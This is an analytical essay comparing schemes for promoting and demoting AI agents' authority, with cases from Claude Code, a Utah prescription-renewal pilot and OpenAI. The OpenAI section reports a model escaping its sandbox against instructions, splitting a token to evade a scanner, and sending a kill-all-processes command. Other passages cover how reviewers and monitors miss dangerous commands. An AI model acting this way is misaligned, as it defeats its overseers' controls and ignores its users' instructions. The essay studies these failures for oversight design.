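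The self-assessment score also measures how well the agent predicts the rules, not whether its actions were right. If an agent found a permitted way to pay a thief, its score would not fall.

Sato's own example, a travel-booking agent, doesn't follow the rules closely. After ten sessions, the agent has undone one of its 47 actions. The formula for precision is:

precision = 1 − (share of actions undone / 0.05)

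This calculation gives 0.57, but the example lists 0.90. After 30 sessions, the agent earns a promotion with a judgment score of 0.88, based on three requests for help. By then, the rules had permitted only 82 percent of its high-confidence actions. The refusals should have blocked the promotion unless they were all more than 30 days old or had gone to a person for review.

The requirement for human approval covers only the agent's official ceiling, which has three levels. Below that ceiling, a company can write rules that let an agent with high enough scores access sensitive data, such as health records, or stop for approval less often. No person has to approve either change when it happens.

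### A formula for each skill

Weber and Taneja's scheme in *The Digital Apprentice* is closer to medical training because an agent has a separate level for each skill. It starts by watching people work. It then writes drafts in a sandbox, and a supervisor reviews every draft. At the next level, its output can be put to real use after a person approves each item. At the top level, it works alone under monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

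The first step needs only a person's permission. For later steps, the company divides the agent's work into windows of equal size and calculates a correction rate for each:

correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct / all outputs in the window

The agent qualifies for promotion if its latest rate meets both conditions:

latest rate < rate three windows earlier

latest rate ≤ a limit set by the company

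If the company can reliably score quality, enough of the agent's outputs must also reach a minimum score. A person then has to authorize the promotion.

The first condition would prevent an agent that needs no corrections from ever being promoted, because its correction rate is already zero and can't fall. For an agent with a steady low rate, meeting the condition is mostly luck. If it needs corrections in 2 percent of cases and each window has 50 cases, its latest rate will be lower than the earlier one only about 35 percent of the time. Changing "less than" to "no more than" would allow an agent with no corrections to meet the condition, and the limit on corrections would still exclude bad agents.

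Weber and Taneja's pilot measured only the quality of a model's answers, so it could not have exposed this flaw. The formula remains untested because nobody in the pilot promoted or demoted an agent.

### One refund agent under both sets of rules

Suppose a refund agent works five sessions a week, with ten refunds in each. A clerk corrects four refunds in the first week, two in the second, one each in the third and fourth, and none after that. The company treats each week as a window and accepts a correction rate of up to 2 percent. To apply Sato's draft, it sets every threshold at 0.8 and, as in Sato's example, counts each session toward all five scores. The agent's other scores are high enough. The table treats each event separately.

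| Event | Sato's draft | Weber and Taneja's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes week 4 | Recommends promotion | Allow promotion |
| It asks for urgent help and nobody answers | Blocks promotion for 30 days and proposes demotion | No effect |
| It undoes one of its last 50 actions by itself | Precision falls to 0.6, which blocks promotion | No effect |
| It finishes week 8 with no new corrections | Recommends promotion | Block promotion |
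| It sits idle for two months | Scores move toward 0.5, but authority stays the same | No effect |

Under Weber and Taneja's rules, the agent can leave the sandbox after week 4, because it needed one correction that week, down from four in week 1. It can qualify to work alone in any of the next three weeks. By week 8, both counts being compared are zero, so there is no decrease and the agent no longer qualifies. If its manager hasn't promoted it by the end of week 7, she can't do so until it makes a mistake and then recovers from it.

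Sato's rule about unanswered requests is worse, because it punishes the agent for the company's failure to respond. An agent that suspects fraud on a Friday evening is right to ask for help, even if nobody answers. Sato calls an unanswered urgent request the riskiest outcome in the system, and such a request is a good reason to review the company's evening staffing. But a company that used these scores to train or choose agents would favor agents that don't ask for help.

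The judgment score also depends on how quickly the person answers. If she approves a request in under 30 seconds, the draft's default rule treats the request as trivial and lowers the agent's score slightly. A clerk who approves everything without reading it will therefore make a careful agent appear to be asking for approval unnecessarily.

The drift toward 0.5 during idle periods applies to low scores as well as high ones. With a half-life of 30 days, a precision score of 0.3 rises to 0.4 after one idle month and to 0.45 after two. Another clause forbids raising a score without new evidence, so the draft contradicts itself. Idleness alone wouldn't earn an agent a promotion if the thresholds are above 0.5, but it would make a bad record look nearly average. A company could fix this by applying the drift only to scores above 0.5.

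### Interns, principals and shadows

*The Agentic Trust Framework*, from an industry group called the Cloud Security Alliance, uses job titles for an agent's level of authority. Agents start as interns and can become juniors, seniors and then principals. Interns mainly read information, and juniors need a person's approval to act. According to a summary titled *Agentic Trust Framework (ATF)*, seniors act within set limits and tell people afterward, while principals work on their own within an approved field. In June, the alliance released a paper on applying the framework, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), for open review.

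An agent must pass five gates before each promotion. Its performance has to be good, its security controls have to withstand a review, its past incidents have to support more trust, and an accountable person has to sign off. The fifth gate is business value. Giving an agent authority that nobody needs it to have adds risk for no benefit. Business value doesn't show whether the agent is trustworthy, but the gate resembles the highway agency's rule that a qualified buyer got no warrant unless the office needed one.

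*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes four levels of authority for each skill. In "shadow", the agent drafts an action but never carries it out. In "assist", a person approves each draft. At the third level, the agent acts and a person checks a sample, and at the fourth, the company only audits its work afterward. A sales agent could be at the fourth level for judging which customers are worth pursuing while still in shadow for negotiating contracts.

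The sampling level is a useful addition because the company keeps collecting evidence after the clerk stops approving everything. Larsen and Moghaddam also keep the current level in a file that no language model may edit. Ordinary software checks that level whenever the agent tries to act outside the company's own files, so an agent can't promote itself by persuading another agent that it deserves more trust.

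But their paper doesn't test its proposal, and it leaves open how good results should lead to promotion. It also suggests judging a trial department mainly by how quickly its agent reaches full autonomy, checked against how often performance worsens or the company has to reverse a change. That could tempt a manager to shorten the trial, and a trial that is too short makes it worthwhile for a hostile agent to wait it out.

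### Taking authority back

Weber and Taneja demote an agent automatically if its correction rate for a skill rises too high or if it meets cases too unlike those it knows. The company has to set the trigger carefully. Suppose it demotes any agent that needs four or more corrections in a week of 50 cases. An agent whose true correction rate has risen to 10 percent has about a 75 percent chance of demotion in any week. But a good agent with a rate of 2 percent has a nearly 2 percent chance each week, and about a 60 percent chance of at least one undeserved demotion in a year.

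That trade-off is probably worthwhile if the agent can regain its level in a few weeks and a missed fault would be expensive. It is less worthwhile if staff have to take over a thousand cases a day at short notice. Companies that can't cope with a false alarm will tend to raise the threshold or ignore it.

The correction rate is also least reliable after the most important promotion, when an agent starts working alone, because people then correct only the mistakes they come across. The rate may fall because nobody is looking for mistakes, so the company needs to keep checking a random sample of the agent's work.

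*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes automatic demotion for AI agents that repair faults in a large cloud network. If too many repairs of one kind fail within a set time, the agents lose authority for that kind only. If failures rise across all kinds of repair, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that the agents resolve more than 90 percent of well-understood faults without help and have caused no harm visible to customers. But the paper doesn't give the number of repairs or the thresholds for promotion, so outsiders can't calculate how much evidence of safety that record provides.

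Sato's demotion rules are backwards, because they let a company automate mild demotions but require a person to approve urgent ones. The draft's introduction contradicts this by saying that companies can automate demotion after strongly negative events. The approval rule is especially awkward after an unanswered call for help, because the software sends the proposed demotion through the same channel that nobody was answering.

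A person's approval has some value here, because a demotion also cancels any authority the agent has passed on to other agents, so a false alarm could interrupt a lot of work. The session in which the call went unanswered has also ended. Even so, a company could suspend the agent first and let a person restore it in the morning.

A demotion should also apply to actions the agent has started but not finished. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when the company lowers the agent's limit. Software that checks orders only when the agent places them would still carry this one out. Shajari's system gives each change in authority a new number and rejects any order approved under an old number. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker, but the same check would stop a refund agent's overnight payments if the agent were demoted before they went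 out.

Shajari would also reduce an agent's authority when conditions change, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. If a company tested its trading agent in calm markets, the test results are less relevant in a crash. Managers do the same with employees when they ask to see every large payment during a wave of fraud.

### Which premises the rules test

The argument for promotion on a record rests on seven premises, and the three most detailed schemes cover them unevenly.

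| Premise | Sato | Weber and Taneja | Larsen and Moghaddam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past conduct predicts later conduct | Recent scores from at least 20 sessions | Correction rates over several windows | No rule yet for using results |
| The record shows good disposition | Rewards asking for help | No test | No test |
| The same agent will use the authority | The record survives a change of model | Updates must pass a quality check | Trust belongs to the skill, with no rule for a new model |
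| The next role resembles the last | Recommends separate records for different work | Separate levels, and checks for unfamiliar cases | Separate levels |
| What kept conduct good will continue | No test | Monitoring continues, but no test without it | Sampling continues at the third level |
| The agent isn't behaving well only to be promoted | Discourages some ways of gaming the scores | No test | No test, but the agent can't edit its level |
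| People can see failures and take authority back | Protected records, but slow urgent demotions | Automatic demotion | Automatic demotion after a severe decline |

Sato addresses disposition more than the others do. An agent that stops and asks when it is unsure shows something like the humility that ten Cate and Chen want in a doctor. But an agent waiting for a chance to do harm would also ask for help at the right moments. Jia Tan did useful work, finished it and adapted to criticism, so he would probably have done well on most of Sato's scores until the month of the attack.

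The alliance's five gates have the same gap, because none of them tests why an agent behaves well. A company could easily add the tests from earlier sections to any of the schemes as an extra condition for promotion. For example, it could leave a temptation where nobody seems to be watching, or run the same cases with and without a reviewer.

Weber and Taneja's scheme makes it particularly hard to assume that the agent being promoted is the same one that earned the record. The system stores each correction and uses it to guide later answers, so the agent changes throughout its trial. This is good for quality, but it means the early windows describe an agent with different memories. At the highest of Malik's five levels, an agent may rewrite its own procedures, so its good record would have earned it permission to change in ways that the record doesn't cover.

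### Limits based on what the company can undo

A company could instead ignore an agent's record and let it act alone only when the action can be undone. The agent could change a customer's address by itself, since someone can change it back, but a person would always have to approve permanently deleting the account. This works even if the company knows nothing about the agent's motives, and the agent can't gain more access by behaving well for a long time.

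Malik's network agents follow a version of this rule. The system saves a device's settings before changing them, restores them if the repair fails, and blocks any action that could affect too many devices or customers. Larsen and Moghaddam keep a person in charge of legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions, even if the agent has done well elsewhere.

Reversibility is hard to judge. A company can restore a router's settings but not the hour of service its customers lost. Reading a file doesn't change it, but if the agent shows the contents to a thief, the disclosure can't be undone. A refund can be reversed in principle, but only if the company can find the customer and the customer still has the money.

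Small reversible actions can also add up to large losses before anyone notices. Suppose an agent issues 500 refunds of $50 a day, and complaints take 30 days to arrive. If every refund were wrong, the company would have paid out $750,000 before the first complaint. Catching the problem in a daily check would reduce this to $25,000. The company therefore needs a limit on total losses and a quick way to find mistakes, as well as a limit on each action.

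Companies can often make an action easier to undo, for example by holding payments for two days or keeping deleted records for a month. Letting an agent release held payments early or permanently erase the deleted records would remove that protection, so those permissions should stay with a person.

A strict rule prevents some valuable work that can't be undone. A hospital couldn't train surgeons if it let them do only reversible work. It accepts the risk because it needs new surgeons, and it has supervisors who can take over during an operation. A company usually has less need for an agent that can sign a $10 million contract alone, since having a person read and sign it costs very little compared with the contract.

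The company can still use the record below that limit. In Shajari's scheme, a responsible person sets a ceiling, and evidence can raise or lower the agent's authority only beneath it. For a refund agent, the ceiling might be the largest total the company could afford to lose before its next check. A good record could then justify fewer approvals or larger refunds within that total, but a clerk would still have to approve anything beyond it.

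## Authority granted in stages so far: coding agents, prescription renewals and laboratory models

Most of these rules have not been put into practice, but programmers have been giving coding agents more freedom without any written rule. Utah has put an AI system on formal probation before it may renew prescriptions alone. OpenAI withdrew access from one of its own models, then restored some of it.

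### Programmers who stop approving each step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits software and runs commands on its user's computer. In early 2026, it asked for approval before each action by default. Users could switch to full auto-approval, which let it work through a session without asking but didn't give it access to anything new.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' choices changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

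Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise agents differently rather than less. New users approve each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely have to interrupt it. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, much as a manager stops reading a trusted clerk's letters but still checks on her.

The other possibility is that their attention fades. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users interrupt fewer than 10 percent of turns. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent. In others, they were tired of waiting or already had the help they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent or supply missing context in only about 3 percent of turns.

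Neither rate shows how many mistakes users catch. If 2 percent of turns contain a serious mistake, someone who interrupts 9 percent of turns could be stopping all of those mistakes or none. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Part of the rise between new and experienced users may also reflect who kept using the agent rather than growing trust. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it or used it less.

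A person's 750 sessions also built up that person's experience rather than the record of one fixed agent, because Anthropic released new models during those months. The longest stretches of unsupervised work grew steadily across these releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45. If users had judged each version separately, we might expect jumps or pauses when a new one arrived. They seem to have carried their trust over from one version to the next, though improvements to the product could also have smoothed the trend.

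Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. When its own staff used the agent, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is decent evidence of growing skill, although Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. It is weaker evidence that people can safely stop checking, because the agent can complete a task and still do damage along the way.

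### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Research on older kinds of automation gives some reason to worry about the users' attention. In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed work on *automation complacency* and concluded that people, including experts, monitor automated systems poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone doesn't fix this. In an experiment that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, people missed more failures when a system had been consistently reliable than when its reliability kept changing. A long clean record can therefore make an agent's next failure harder to catch.

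Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 percent of the requests were safe. Users do seem to look harder at plans, rejecting 39 percent of those the agent presents for approval.

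In a more direct test, also run by Anthropic, a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command only 13.6 percent of the time. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose database is at risk. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about. Real users might do better, but they would have to do several times better before their approval counted as much of a safeguard.

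An automated check called *auto mode* blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It examines each action the agent proposes and stops those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems other than the user's. Of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, the human testers caught six, or about 5 percent. Adding a person after the automated check would therefore have helped little, partly because people and the check seem to have missed many of the same commands.

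In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. New users could now start with a level of autonomy that earlier users had typically adopted only after hundreds of sessions, but with an automated reviewer, which full auto-approval had lacked. Anthropic based the change on tests of the reviewer rather than on an agent's track record with a particular user.

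That may well have been an improvement. A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off, so the realistic alternative was often no reviewer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and Anthropic was about to launch the feature. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

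### Utah's 250 patients

Doctors face a similar problem when they have to approve a prescription that software recommends. Doctronic, a health technology company, wants its AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. A Utah program lets the state waive certain rules for a limited trial of such a product.

The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The AI checks pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in her health. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, and it must send complicated cases to a physician.

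The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, although it is still headed "Draft Agreement".

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
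| 3 | Everyone later | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The 250 in the contract refers to patients. Healthesystems also reports 250 patients, but Drug Topics (2026) reports 250 requests, and other press accounts describe 250 renewals in each class of drug.

The difference matters because the list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries in at least nine classes. A rule of 250 per class would require more than 2,000 reviewed renewals, while 250 patients in total would average little more than one per drug. Common blood pressure pills will probably appear many times and some riskier drugs not at all. Even a first phase without errors would therefore reveal almost nothing about the rarer drugs, and the usual limits on what 250 clean cases can prove would also apply.

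The contract also sets no minimum results for moving to the next phase, though it requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, how many requests the AI approves and how often a prescription reaches the pharmacy. The state has since said that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase. Without a set threshold, officials can use their judgment about an unusual case, but they can also accept a disappointing result.

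In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and says that clinical outcomes will feed back into the AI's training. The proposal does not require a changed system to repeat the first phase, so the AI that works with light supervision may differ from the one the physicians checked.

### What the physicians' agreement means

In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them, and agreement rose to 97 percent after a second review. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals. Physicians disagreed with about 65 of these at first and about 22 after the second review.

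The second review therefore settled about two-thirds of the disagreements in the AI's favor, perhaps because the first physicians had been too cautious. But by the state's account, only cases where the AI and the physician disagree get further review. That review misses any mistake they both make, and it can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it.

The reviewers weren't independent of Doctronic either. The contract requires monthly reports on what the company's "in-house licensed physicians" have observed, but it doesn't require an outside reviewer. Even honest doctors may find it awkward to keep rejecting their employer's product. The reviewers did reject 9 percent of recommendations at first, so they weren't approving everything automatically.

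Agreement can also overstate accuracy when reviewers see the AI's recommendation before deciding. Utah could ask a second group of physicians to decide the same requests without seeing the recommendations. It could also add a few plainly unsafe renewals to the queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and count how many the reviewers stop. The 97 percent agreement rate is good evidence of accuracy if reviewers catch nearly all of them, but very weak evidence if they catch only one in seven.

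Doctronic's earlier evidence is a poor substitute. Its proposal cites a study in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care visits. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, and urgent care is different work from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a physician may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects or notice that the drug has stopped working. Without that reassessment, a patient can spend years on an outdated treatment.

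The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), two state directors answered that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot was already operating safely because it was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal. They noted that the board's role was advisory and invited it to examine the results.

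The state's answer is reasonable as long as the physicians pay attention, but its assurance that a physician approves every renewal applies only to the first phase. The directors promise a review soon after each prescription in the second phase and random sampling in the third, so in either phase a prescription can reach a patient before any physician has seen it. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month in the third phase and ten are wrong, a 10 percent sample has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 5 percent sample about a 40 percent chance. Most of the affected patients would have to rely on a pharmacist or their own symptoms to reveal the mistake.

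About three months after launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

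AI prescription renewals should be compared with ordinary medical practice, not with a perfect doctor. In a memo of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) observes that clinicians often work through queues of renewals with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills without a doctor's permission. But the office concedes that a patient's full medical history matters most in long-term illness. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but usually not her latest kidney tests.

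The memo also proposes narrowing the AI's authority, a partial demotion without a known failure. It would remove flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeats from the list of drugs the AI can renew. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician at about day 90. These proposals came from clinicians' knowledge of the drugs, and a clean record from the first 250 patients could hardly have prompted them.

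The state office also proposes removing Doctronic's malpractice waiver and lifting its cap on claims for AI renewals. The company's terms of service said that it couldn't be held liable for malpractice, and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. An AI has no license to lose, but a company that might have to compensate patients has a reason to keep looking for errors after physicians stop checking every case.

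### How OpenAI withdrew access and restored it

Utah considered narrowing its AI's work even though the AI hadn't caused a serious reported incident. OpenAI, by contrast, restricted an internal model because of what it had done. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and a limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring.

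In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for participants to submit results to GitHub, a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posting its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point.

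In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers. A scanner blocked it after detecting a password-like token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. It wrote, both in comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

Each step could look harmless on its own, so a clerk or an automated check that judged actions one at a time might have approved them all. Greater skill also made this failure possible. The older models had a record of staying inside the sandbox partly because they couldn't get out.

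OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and had no effect, but the model's decision to send it is worrying.

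OpenAI gives no detection rate and doesn't say how many situations it replayed. It also built the safeguards after studying these failures, so catching them again is easier than catching a new kind. In several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI has not seen the model seriously circumvent the safeguards. That is encouraging, but without knowing how much work the model did, outsiders can't calculate how rare such cases are now.

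The intrusion at Hugging Face that July also began in a test environment. Developers therefore have to treat the access a model has during testing as real authority, even before they let anyone use it for ordinary work.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI was judging conduct as well as capability, and it gave up the planned launch because of the result. But the public hadn't started using the model, so OpenAI didn't have to withdraw it from public use.

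### Can people take authority back once they depend on it?

OpenAI's two decisions show that a developer can hold back a model that few people rely on. The company's reversal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 is a better test because that model was already in public use. OpenAI could act within days because the previous version was ready to replace it.

A programmer can demote Claude Code with a keystroke, so that it needs her approval for each command again. This protects her only if she actually checks the commands, and she may catch only one dangerous command in seven. Months of letting the agent run may also have left her out of practice.

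Work also expands to fill the time an agent saves. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes for review than those who don't, though they may have been more productive to begin with. If auto mode does cause the difference, switching it off would cut a team's output by a fifth, and a manager who had promised customers the higher output would hesitate to do that.

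In Utah, the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. During the first phase, physicians approve every renewal, so they could keep renewing prescriptions without the AI's recommendation. By the third phase, they review only 5 to 10 percent. Returning to the first phase would then take 10 to 20 times as many reviews, and Doctronic might not have enough physicians to do them.

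The patients who gain most from the service would be the hardest to send elsewhere. By one estimate in the state's memo, 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment. In some cases a pharmacist can provide an emergency refill that lasts a month, but after that, a sudden shutdown could leave people without their blood pressure pills. An official who suspects a fault would have to weigh that harm against the risk of letting the AI continue to renew prescriptions.

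The AI's authority ends after 12 months unless Doctronic requests an extension and the state grants it. The contract allows only one extension, of up to another 12 months. This default makes a disappointing pilot easier to stop, but it doesn't provide the doctors who would take over.

A company could test whether it can still do without its agent by sending all refunds back to the clerks for one unannounced day each month. It could include a few false claims, then measure how long customers wait and how many of the false claims get through. If the clerks can't cope for a day, the company shouldn't count on being able to demote the agent in an emergency.
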